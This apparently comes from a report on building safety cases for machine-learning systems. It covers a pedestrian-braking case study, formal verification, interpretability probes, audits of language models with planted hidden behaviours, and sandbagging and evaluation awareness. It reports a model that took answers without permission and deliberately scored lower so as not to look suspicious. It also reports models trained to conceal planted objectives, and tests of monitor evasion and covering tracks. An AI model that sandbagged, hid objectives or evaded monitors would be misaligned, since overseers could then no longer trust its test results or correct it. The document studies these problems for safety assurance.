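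It may also be unclear which mixture the data should match. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present a complete safety case for the trained component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. They had to choose what share of the pedestrians in their data should be children. In Sweden, people under 20 make up 23% of the population, 27% of pedestrians in accidents with vehicles and 12% of those killed. The team chose 12.5%, roughly matching the share of deaths, and then raised the share of women to reduce gender bias. This is a reasonable choice for a safety system, but the failure rate in use depends on how often vehicles encounter each group on the road, which none of these figures measures.

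### Asking less of the detector

Narrowing the operational design domain reduces how much the developer needs to know. In the example, a detector used only by day has a failure rate of 0.1%, and the share of night scenes no longer matters. SMIRK's domain is much narrower: single-lane country roads in clear daylight with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Borg and colleagues chose ideal conditions so that they could finish the whole safety case.

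The remaining doubt is whether the car will stay inside the domain, which requires someone or something to notice when it is getting dark. During SMIRK's development, a monitor that checked the whole camera image gave promising results for nightfall and heavy fog. Drivers may be harder to predict. ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a driver who has come to rely on automatic braking by day may still rely on it at night.

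Restricting a system to a narrow domain increases confidence but makes the system less useful. A daytime-only service loses 40% of the scenes in the example, and few real roads would meet SMIRK's conditions for long. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd argue that the limits can be temporary. The developer starts with tight restrictions, learns from operation and relaxes them step by step, repeating the safety assessment each time. However, a fleet that drives only by day collects no night scenes, so the developer has to get those another way, for example by recording at night while a human drives. Narrowing the domain therefore makes sense when the restricted service is worth having in itself, such as a shuttle on a fixed daytime route, but it only postpones the problem if most of the benefit lies in the difficult conditions.

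A developer can also simplify the requirement, for example by requiring the car to detect every obstacle. Nobody then has to define a pedestrian, but the developer must decide what counts as an obstacle, and a car that brakes for more things will brake unnecessarily more often. SMIRK's hazard analysis rated unnecessary braking, or "ghost braking", as potentially fatal and almost impossible for the driver to counteract, whereas the driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian. SMIRK must therefore brake only for pedestrians, so it is correct for it to ignore a traffic cone.

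### Covering the conditions that remain

Within the domain, the developer can list known triggering conditions, such as glare or a partly hidden pedestrian, and test each one. This removes doubt about the listed conditions but does not show that the list is complete. Burton and Herd therefore want observations from real roads to confirm its completeness, though they warn that these observations will be convincing only if the domain is restricted enough.

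Conditions also occur in combination. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists six features that could affect a stop-sign detector: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of it is hidden. Each has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations. A developer is unlikely to find real images of all of them.

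For SMIRK's system tests, Borg and colleagues identified 2,430 combinations of values for six features, including the pedestrian's appearance, speed and direction. They reduced these to 25 using pairwise testing, which selects a small set of scenarios so that every pair of values occurs at least once. This method works well if failures depend on one or two conditions, but it can miss a failure that needs three, such as one that occurs only when the pedestrian is a construction worker, is running and is far from the car.

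The 25 scenarios also do not provide the full pairwise coverage that the safety case relies on. Six appearances and five directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario can cover only one. The published list covers 21 pairs, and no scenario has a child walking straight towards the car. An outside reader could find this gap by counting, because the team published every scenario.

Even complete coverage shows only that the tests included each condition. To calculate a failure rate, the developer also needs to know how often each condition occurs in real use.

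### Checking labels and separating the data

Label audits check whether the test's labels are correct. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues describe training the people who draw the boxes around signs and then checking a random sample of their work. This can estimate the overall error rate, but it may not reveal errors that labellers and the detector share. Suppose labellers overlook 1 pedestrian in 1,000, usually someone in deep shadow, and a pedestrian detector misses half of those people too. The test then fails to count 5 misses per 10,000 pedestrians, five times the limit if the developer claims a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000. Auditors who look at the same dark images will probably overlook the same people, so they need better information, such as readings from a heat sensor.

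Independent test data address the doubt that the model has only memorised its training examples. Borg and colleagues split their data by simulated person. They trained the model on images of a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in a business suit. The final verification set showed a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom had appeared in earlier data. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model ran the verification. But all the images came from the same simulator and showed the same kind of road in the same weather, so the sets were independent only in the people they showed.

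Synthetic data can supply rare scenes, but Burton and Herd warn that if the images differ from real streets, unknown triggering conditions are more likely to stay hidden. In SMIRK's simulator, for example, almost nothing varied between scenes except the clouds, and objects appeared only if someone had scripted them. The model could not tell pedestrians from simple geometric shapes until the SMIRK team added images of cylinders to the training data. Real streets contain countless objects that are not pedestrians, and the team says that how to specify such examples for a simulator is an open question.

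In a safety analysis of observed errors, the developer asks what caused each kind of error and whether it could lead to harm, then changes the requirements, the data or the design. This reduces uncertainty about whether the team has been measuring the right properties. The analysis can only start from errors found in testing, so it depends on all the measures above.

### AMLAS, a sequence of stages

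AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, divides this work into six stages. Each stage produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with the stop-sign detector.

1. **Scoping.** The team takes the safety requirements for the whole vehicle and works out what the trained component must contribute. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
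2. **Requirements for the model.** The team translates these into quantities that it can measure on a model. The example uses a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90 under every listed condition. Because an average can hide a failure on one of the three original limits, the team must show that a model with this score also meets them.
3. **Data.** The team sets requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and records how the data meet them. The example images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team removes signs that British roads do not have. It also adds synthetic images because there are too few of heavy rain.
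4. **Learning.** Developers keep a log of their design choices and test candidate models on internal data.
5. **Verification.** Independent testers use data that played no part in development, and may add formal proofs of narrow properties.
6. **Deployment.** The team repeats tests on the car's own hardware, where a compressed version of the model may perform worse, and records the assumptions that operators must monitor.

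AMLAS helps a reviewer trace each test back to a hazard, but it does not supply the operational profile. The example calls for equal numbers of every road sign, and AMLAS recommends verification data with extra difficult cases. Both choices help expose faults, but the results do not give the failure rate on the road unless someone reweights them, as in the day and night example. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that how to justify the data requirements in terms of safety is still an open question.

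Other teams have applied the method to a wildfire alert system and to software that recommends treatment for sepsis. Most uses so far involve supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples.

### What SMIRK's results support

SMIRK is one of the few cases in which outsiders can check the whole chain, because its code, data and all 34 items of evidence that AMLAS prescribes are public. The trained component consists of a pedestrian detector and a monitor that rejects detections of unfamiliar objects. These are the main results on the verification data:

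| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | at most 1% as specified, 3% as assessed | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row does not support Borg and colleagues' conclusion that the component meets every requirement. The specification requires that in 99% of five-image sequences, the system misses a pedestrian in no more than one image. The assessment allowed 3% of sequences to fail instead of 1%, and the result of 2.3% meets only the looser limit. Without the monitor, the detector would have met the stricter limit but failed the requirement on false detections.

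In all 25 system tests with pedestrians, SMIRK recognised the person in the first possible image and began to brake, but the car still hit two people. One started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and had hardly slowed when it hit them. The car hit the other person at about 3 metres per second, after slowing from 11. Both tests counted as passes because the requirement was to start braking. The tests support the claim about recognition, but a claim about collisions would also need evidence about distances, speeds and brakes.

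The team lists other gaps. SMIRK has run only in simulation, where all pedestrians share one radar signature and all geometric shapes share another, so a real radar might behave differently. The complete component found only 78% of pedestrians at the edge of the image, a known weakness. The monitor was too unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

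### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Burton and Herd examine a similar monitor in their table of measures for a pedestrian detector, which matches each weakness in the argument with ways to reduce it:

| Part of the argument | Source of doubt | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| The range of inputs is well defined (evidence) | Nobody fully understands what constitutes a pedestrian | Detect all obstacles; restrict the environment; keep collecting observations in use |
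| The requirements are complete (inference) | The measured properties may not reflect the weaknesses that cause harm | Systematic safety analysis based on measured performance |
| Safeguards catch the model's errors (context) | Out-of-distribution inputs are hard to define | The same measures as in the first row |
| Safeguards catch the model's errors (evidence) | It is hard to tell how well the safeguard works | Dedicated tests, including synthetic and altered images |
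| Safeguards catch the model's errors (inference) | Unfamiliar inputs may not cause the failures that matter | Safety analysis, with experiments on how often such inputs occur and cause errors |

The last three rows concern out-of-distribution detection, and all three doubts arise with SMIRK. Its monitor is an autoencoder, which compresses an image to about 3% of its size and then reconstructs it. The team trained it on the development images, so it should reconstruct familiar things well and unfamiliar things badly. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar, does not brake for it, and keeps ignoring it in later images.

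The monitor cut false detections by more than 90%, but it increased the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. (Another table in the paper gives 2,972.) Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 involved adult men, and the only adult man in the verification data was a construction worker. The detector had found him in nearly every image, but the monitor rejected some of those detections, probably because nobody in the training data looked like him.

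The construction worker example illustrates the doubt about context. SMIRK's specification lists road workers among the people who may appear in its domain, so he was a normal input by that standard, even though he was unlike the training data. A developer who has not settled whether the specification or the training data defines a normal input cannot say whether the monitor was right to reject him.

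The evidence about the monitor is narrow because the tests used spheres, cones, cubes and pyramids as the unfamiliar objects. The monitor rejected all of them in the final tests, but this gives little reason to expect it would reject a deer or a drifting plastic bag. More realistic synthetic objects would make better evidence, although the developer would have to justify their realism too.

A lower count of false detections does not necessarily mean less ghost braking, because the count included poorly placed boxes around real children, for whom braking would have been right. The additional misses all occurred within 50 metres, where a missed pedestrian is most dangerous. A safety case that relies on such a monitor should therefore report the misses it causes for each kind of pedestrian, as well as the false detections it prevents.

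### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for, and recent cases

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published guidance for carmakers on these questions, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, and its framework covers the whole life of such a system. Developers have to derive suitable safety requirements, consider the quality and completeness of the data, and design the system to control failures. They also have to consider their software tools, verify and validate the system, and assemble the evidence for an assurance argument.

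The ISO document focuses on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. A developer who follows it still has to argue that a given data set or monitor is good enough for a given car.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, works through the example of an object detector as far as the assurance argument, though it does not address every requirement. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for developing safe data sets in line with ISO/PAS 8800.

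Newer driving systems use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take instructions in ordinary language as well as camera images, and produce driving actions along with an explanation in words. A passenger might tell the car to reverse, which is safe on an empty drive but dangerous with a child behind the car. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) offer two reusable argument structures, one for showing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and the other for showing that it accepts safe ones. Each breaks its claim down by driving situation, such as changing lanes, overtaking or reversing.

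Yu and colleagues extended a standard hazard analysis to find the situations and to record what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. They then applied the structures to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in the CARLA simulator. The result shows which claims need evidence, but they do not report how often SimLingo wrongly accepts or rejects instructions. They leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work. These instructions are a large part of the problem, because even a developer who can list nine driving situations cannot list everything a passenger might say or specify how often they might say it.

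Matching tests to real use is even harder for general-purpose language models. Their users set few limits on the task, so there is no obvious equivalent of a defined setting such as a dry country road, and many answers have no agreed label to check them against. Lee and colleagues observe that developers therefore often argue that a model is no worse than the people or software it replaces, or rely on substitutes for labels, such as agreement among experts. A comparison avoids the need for a perfect answer key, but the model and what it replaces still have to be tested on the same mixture of requests, and that mixture has to match real use.

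## What can be learned by looking inside the model?

A test shows what a model did on the inputs tested. Developers can also study all of a neural network's weights and operations directly. Formal verification proves mathematically that the output meets a condition for every input in a stated set, including inputs that are never run. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a network represent and how they produce the output.

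### Proving a property for every nearby input

The property that researchers verify most often is local robustness. A network *f* is locally robust at an input *x₀*, such as one photograph, if no change of input within a set distance *ε* changes the output class:

$$\forall x:\quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(f(x)) = \text{class}(f(x_0))$$

For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel value. With *ε* = 2/255, each value may go up or down by up to two steps on a scale of 255. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ images lie within that distance of it, which is too many to test.

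A verifier calculates the range of values that each neuron can take. Consider a neuron that computes *y* = max(0, 2*x* − 1), where *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Then 2*x* − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Taking the maximum with 0 replaces negative values with 0, so *y* lies between 0 and 0.2. If the limit on *y* is 0.5, this proves that *y* stays within the limit for every *x* in the range, without running the neuron. In a whole network, the verifier uses the range of *y* as an input range for the next layer and continues to the output. If the lowest possible score for the original class is higher than the highest possible score for any other class, the network is locally robust at that input.

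The ranges tend to become too wide from layer to layer. Suppose a second neuron computes *z* = max(0, 1 − 2*x*), which also lies between 0 and 0.2, and the next layer adds the two. Adding the ranges gives 0 to 0.4, which is too wide to prove a limit of 0.3. The sum never exceeds 0.2, because the two neurons are never active for the same *x*. The verifier can prove this by splitting the range at *x* = 0.5 and checking each half separately, because one of the neurons is always 0 in each half. The strongest tools combine this technique, called branch and bound, with sloping lines as bounds, which keep track of how each neuron depends on the input.

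Each neuron that could be active or inactive can double the number of cases a verifier must check. The general verification problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance quickly. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains, verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete. A proof from such a verifier should be correct, but the verifier's failure to find one does not mean that the property is false.

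### How large a network can be verified?

Research groups compare their verifiers every year in a competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 3,373 problems in the main track, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. These are some of its results:

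| Network | Inputs that each property covers | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | One photograph with changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | One image of 52 × 52 pixels with small changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Vision transformers, under 80,000 parameters | One small image with changes of one step per value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
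| Indoor object classifiers | One view with tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | One sign with changes of 1 to 15 steps per value | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ACAS Xu aircraft collision avoidance, 13,000 parameters | A whole region of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a model is to verify. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG-16, yet the winner left 77 of their 200 properties undecided. The α,β-CROWN team, which built this benchmark, had removed the easy cases. Transformers multiply internal values together, which makes tight bounds harder to calculate. Large language models are also transformers, and proofs about them still cover only small pieces of the model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a finding about a single input and tries to prove that it holds for all inputs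 very close to that one. It does this for single early layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

The YOLO network is the most similar of these to the pedestrian detector. Its designers replaced most of the original detector with a much smaller network to make verification feasible. Each property requires that the network still detect the object with at least one box after any permitted change. These properties don't limit false detections, which SMIRK's hazard analysis rated as potentially fatal.

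Training a network so that its properties are easy to prove tends to lower its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, but the verifier could prove the answer correct throughout a two-step neighbourhood for only 66.0%. A network trained for an eight-step neighbourhood classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove the answer correct throughout that neighbourhood for 35.5%. Part of the gap between the accuracy and the proven share comes from limited computing time. In the two-step case, the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 6.6% of the images.

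### What a proof leaves open

Local robustness may have little to do with safety. The camera movements in the indoor benchmark are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than the vibration of a moving car. A pedestrian who steps from sunlight into shade changes the image by much more than two steps per pixel. A detector can also be locally robust when its answer is wrong. If it misses a pedestrian in the original photograph, a proof of robustness means that it misses the same pedestrian in every neighbouring photograph.

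Each of these image proofs also covers only the neighbourhood of one chosen input. Proofs for 10,000 photographs are still results for a sample, and as with test results, whether they support a claim about driving on the road depends on the operational profile. Burton groups formal verification with inspection of a network's internals as evidence about the model's weaknesses, which strengthens the argument from measured failure rates.

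A proof removes much more doubt when the inputs are few and engineers can write the safety requirement in terms of them. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers that describe the position and motion of two aircraft and advise the pilot which way to turn. A property can therefore cover every situation in a region that an engineer understands, rather than just a sample. When researchers first tried to verify these properties, some checks took days and others never finished. The best tools can now prove or disprove each of the 186 properties within about two minutes. The pedestrian detector has no such property, because nobody can write a formula that separates images containing a pedestrian from the rest.

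Text raises the same difficulty. One benchmark in the competition uses small classifiers, such as one that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The benchmark's designers reword a sentence in several ways, draw the smallest box around the resulting points, and ask for a proof that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. The winner proved 418 of these properties and found counterexamples to 662. But a counterexample may be a point that no real sentence produces, and a proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box.

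The verifier itself may be wrong. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 50 deliberately false properties. The winner found a counterexample to every one, but two other tools reported proofs for 12 and 18 of them and received points for those proofs. Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the competition accepts a proof unless another tool refutes it. In 2026, a tool that ranked tenth overall reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties. Those proofs may be correct, but no other tool confirmed more than 123 of them.

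Rounding adds further doubt, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic but computer chips round their results. In 2025 the organisers found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware. A developer who proves a property of the original network must therefore also argue that the property holds for the version in the car. The organisers' long-term goal is for each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Such proofs would also help with verifiers that AI systems write. The coding agent Claude Code wrote most of the 2026 runner-up over two months, and the verifier solved 3,108 problems with no answer marked wrong.

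In safety cases today, formal proofs often support claims about the simple parts around a trained model. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that inspects a nuclear store, with a controller that slows it when radiation exceeds one threshold and stops it above a second. A model checker, which explores every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach, verifies such rules. The team's software rewrites the affected part of the safety argument whenever the specification or the results of the probabilistic checks change. In a car, a similar proof could show that the controller always brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian nearby, but not that the detector will report a pedestrian who is there.

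### Probes and learned features

The properties that matter most in a language model, such as honesty, have no formal definition, so no one can prove that a model has them. Interpretability researchers look for signs of them in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads these activations. To build one for dishonesty, a researcher collects honest and dishonest answers, records the activations *h* for each, and trains a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

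$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

is high for the dishonest answers and low for the honest ones. A high score on a new answer then raises an alarm. The probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, which may be the subject or the tone and not dishonesty. Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it.

Lowering the threshold for an alarm reduces misses but increases false alarms, and the share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a probe flags 95% of dishonest answers and 1% of honest ones, and 1 answer in 10,000 is dishonest. In a million answers, it would flag 95 of the 100 dishonest ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be correct. A safety case that relies on a probe needs both error rates, measured on answers like those in real use.

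Researchers must decide in advance what to look for when they use a probe, but not when they use a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder rewrites each list of activations as a combination of features taken from a much larger set, with only a few features active at once. Researchers then read the passages of text that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "criticism of government". The label is an interpretation and may be wrong or too broad. An activation oracle is a second language model trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary words, though its answers may also be wrong.

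### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test whether such tools find real problems by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and seeing whether auditors who do not know what it is can find it. The results give an estimate of how often an audit would miss a problem of that kind.

The best-known exercise of this type is reported in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes the set-up. One group trained a language model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four other teams, who did not know the objective, investigated the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Three teams found the objective, relying heavily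 on samples of the training data. The fourth had no access to those samples and failed.

This exercise is good evidence for giving auditors the training data but weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams had both. It involved only four teams and one model. That model had a hidden objective, so the exercise did not measure how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model that has none.

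Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, repeated the idea on a larger scale, with an AI agent in place of the human teams. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, one version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on invented documents that describe it or on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models to conceal the behaviour, either by teaching them to imitate evasive answers or by using a stronger method that also penalises confessions.

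The investigator, an agent based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each version 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second language model writes many varied openings of text and the target model continues them, so it uses no information from inside the target model.

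The tools that read or alter activations did worse than that, and their results varied by target. On models trained with invented documents and the weaker concealment method, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools on 6 of the 14 models in this group, so even that gain may be overstated. On models with the stronger concealment training, the internal tools lowered success by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little overall benefit on any group. The worst tool pushed the target's activations in the direction associated with honesty, and it cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

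The models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment method were the hardest. Success on them averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Why a clean result is weaker than a finding

These rates give a rough limit on how much an audit that finds nothing should raise confidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. If the model has a hidden behaviour, an audit with the best tool misses it with probability 0.42. If it has none, the audit finds nothing with probability at most 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1/0.42, or about 2.4, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 70% at most. For the hardest group of models, the average miss rate is 0.778, so the ratio is at most about 1.3 and the probability rises to about 56% at most.

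These figures are illustrative, because real hidden behaviours may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Repeating the audit has limited value, because a method unsuited to a behaviour will probably miss it the second time too. Using only chat, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff.

All 56 models in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the agent's false-alarm rate on unaltered models is unknown. Even a successful run could include nine wrong guesses out of ten. An auditor would therefore need to check the agent's guesses before relying on any of them.

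A lead can become strong evidence, however, because the auditor can check it. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards the regulation of AI. In one version of the model, which was among those used to tune the tools, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had shown active features related to regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked the model about specific laws until the bias appeared in its answers. Once the auditor can reproduce the behaviour, the reliability of the original clue no longer matters. Anyone can likewise check a verifier's counterexample by running it through the network.

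When auditors find no problem, that result can't be checked in the same way. Its value as evidence depends on whether they looked in the right place with a method that could have detected a problem. A formal proof is stronger evidence because it rules out every counterexample in the stated set if the verifier is sound, but it doesn't cover inputs outside that set.

### The dispute over internal evidence

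Supporters of interpretability argue that behaviour alone cannot settle some questions. Two models may give the same answers in every test for different reasons, and only one may behave well elsewhere. The argument is strongest if a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour, for instance by performing badly on purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a model's outputs alone were not enough to identify models that did this. They also cite a method that compares a model's activations before and after additional training. This method was significantly better than prompting at inferring what that training was about.

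Sceptics can reply that, in the most direct comparison so far, the best tools used only text. The internal tools helped least on the models trained hardest to conceal something, which are the ones that matter most for safety. Even relevant clues did not always help. When the agent investigated a model that cheats on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code, the autoencoder displayed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent did not work out what they implied. The planted behaviours may also be unrealistically easy to find, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A tendency that develops gradually throughout training might leave no such trace.

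Part of the disagreement concerns the agent doing the investigating. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often ignored a useful tool or used it badly, and they suggest that better agents may need less help to use such tools well. If so, poor results with a small model are weak evidence of what a stronger one could learn from the same activations. But better agents may improve text-based audits just as much, so researchers have to repeat the comparison with each generation of agents.

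For now, a developer can use interpretability in a safety case mainly to look for problems and to explain those that tests reveal. If the developer also wants to count an audit that found no problems as evidence of safety, the case should state how often the same auditors, with the same tools and access, found behaviours planted in similar models. Reviewers need that figure to judge how much the audit result means. The case should also include results from models with nothing planted, so that reviewers can judge a suspected problem that nobody has confirmed.

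## What if a model behaves differently when it is tested?

Unlike a pedestrian detector, which processes test images exactly as it processes images from the road, a language model may behave differently in a test than in real work. The wording of a task, the files on the computer or the people mentioned can suggest to the model that the situation is artificial. Its score also depends on how skilfully the testers prompt it. A dangerous model can therefore produce reassuring results even on many well-chosen tests.

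### Weak elicitation, sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Elicitation means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability in a test. If elicitation is weak, the model fails at something it could do. A model that cannot find a software flaw when asked once may find it with a debugger, a better prompt and fifty tries. Testers often lack the time and money for this. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators under pressure from the pace of development and the rapidly rising cost of computing. Users, however, can keep improving their prompts for months after release.

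Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's real ability in a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an example from the report Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos model. A model obtained the answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Hiding stolen answers is less serious than hiding a dangerous ability, but the model still chose its score to influence whoever read it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) points out that developers can also cause hidden underperformance by accident. For example, a developer who tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model may only teach it to answer as if the knowledge were gone.

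Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, or might be. It can lead to sandbagging, but it also affects tests of conduct, where the model's ability is not in doubt. A model that suspects it is being tested might refuse a harmful request that it would carry out outside a test.

### The effect on the likelihood ratio

Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a model without the ability fails the test 95% of the time. If elicitation is so weak that a model with the ability also fails half the time, the likelihood ratio of a failed test is 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. The odds that the model lacks the ability rise from 4:1 to 7.6:1, which raises the reviewer's confidence to only 88%. If better elicitation cuts the failure rate of a model with the ability to 5%, the ratio is 19, the odds become 76:1 and confidence reaches 98.7%. A failed test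 then leaves the reviewer with about one-ninth as much doubt as it does under weak elicitation.

Sandbagging limits what better elicitation can achieve. Let *s* be the probability that a capable model hides the ability successfully, and *e* the probability that testers fail to bring it out of a capable model that is not hiding it. Then

$$P(\text{fail} \mid \text{capable}) = s + (1-s)\,e$$

With *e* at 5% and *s* at 10%, a capable model fails the test 14.5% of the time, and a failed test raises the reviewer's confidence to 96.3%. If elicitation always worked on models that hide nothing, that confidence would be 97.4%. Ruling out sandbagging would bring it to 98.7%, so at these rates the testers should spend their effort on sandbagging.

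Evaluation awareness has a similar effect on claims about conduct. Suppose the claim is that a coding model will not insert malicious code in real work. If the claim is true, the model passes the test 99% of the time. If it is false, but the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, it still passes at least 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1.1, and a pass raises 80% confidence in the claim to no more than 81.5%. Repeating the test helps if recognition varies by chance from run to run, because the model will eventually fail to recognise it. Repetition does not help if the model can recognise the test every time from some feature of it.

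### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's scheming case, introduced earlier, depends heavily on failed tests. Phuong and colleagues published it in 2025 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. The top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm in its deployment, which means use inside the company, even if it were misaligned. As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* sets out, two claims support it:

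1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their company, so a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill.
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities. The evidence is a set of 16 evaluations, five for stealth and eleven for situational awareness.

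In the stealth tests, the model has to remove traces of its actions, phrase forbidden content so that an automated monitor misses it, break rules strategically over a long task, evade oversight, and steer a human's decision. DeepMind compared the model's performance with that of human participants. In nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests, the model can finish its task only if it infers that it must change a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs.

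*Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) reports that, even with 50 retries, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a low success rate on three of the five stealth challenges (covering its tracks, evading the monitor and breaking rules strategically). It also did poorly on situational awareness. Retrying many times is a simple form of elicitation. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts. Retries do little against sandbagging, because a model that hides an ability can hide it on every attempt.

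DeepMind's researchers listed many of the defeaters themselves. Several concern how much stealth a model would need. It might act too fast for human overseers, have more opportunities than an employee, or write code that no reviewer can understand. The company might also oversee it less closely than it oversees staff, because close oversight is expensive. Other defeaters concern the tests. The tasks may be too hard or too specific, so that failing them shows little about real sabotage. The human results used for comparison are few and noisy. Finally, poor elicitation, sandbagging or evaluation awareness may have lowered the scores, so a low score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

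The last of these doubts affects both sets of tests. Suppose each set wrongly clears one in ten models that have the ability it tests for. If the errors are independent, only one in a hundred models with both abilities will be cleared by both sets. If the errors all come from the same models sandbagging, one in ten will be cleared by both, and the second set adds nothing. Situationally aware models are also the most able to recognise a test of situational awareness and deliberately fail it. DeepMind limited the case to the tested model and its immediate successors within four months, which guards against new abilities in later models but not against hidden abilities in the tested one.

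### Using further training to bring out hidden abilities

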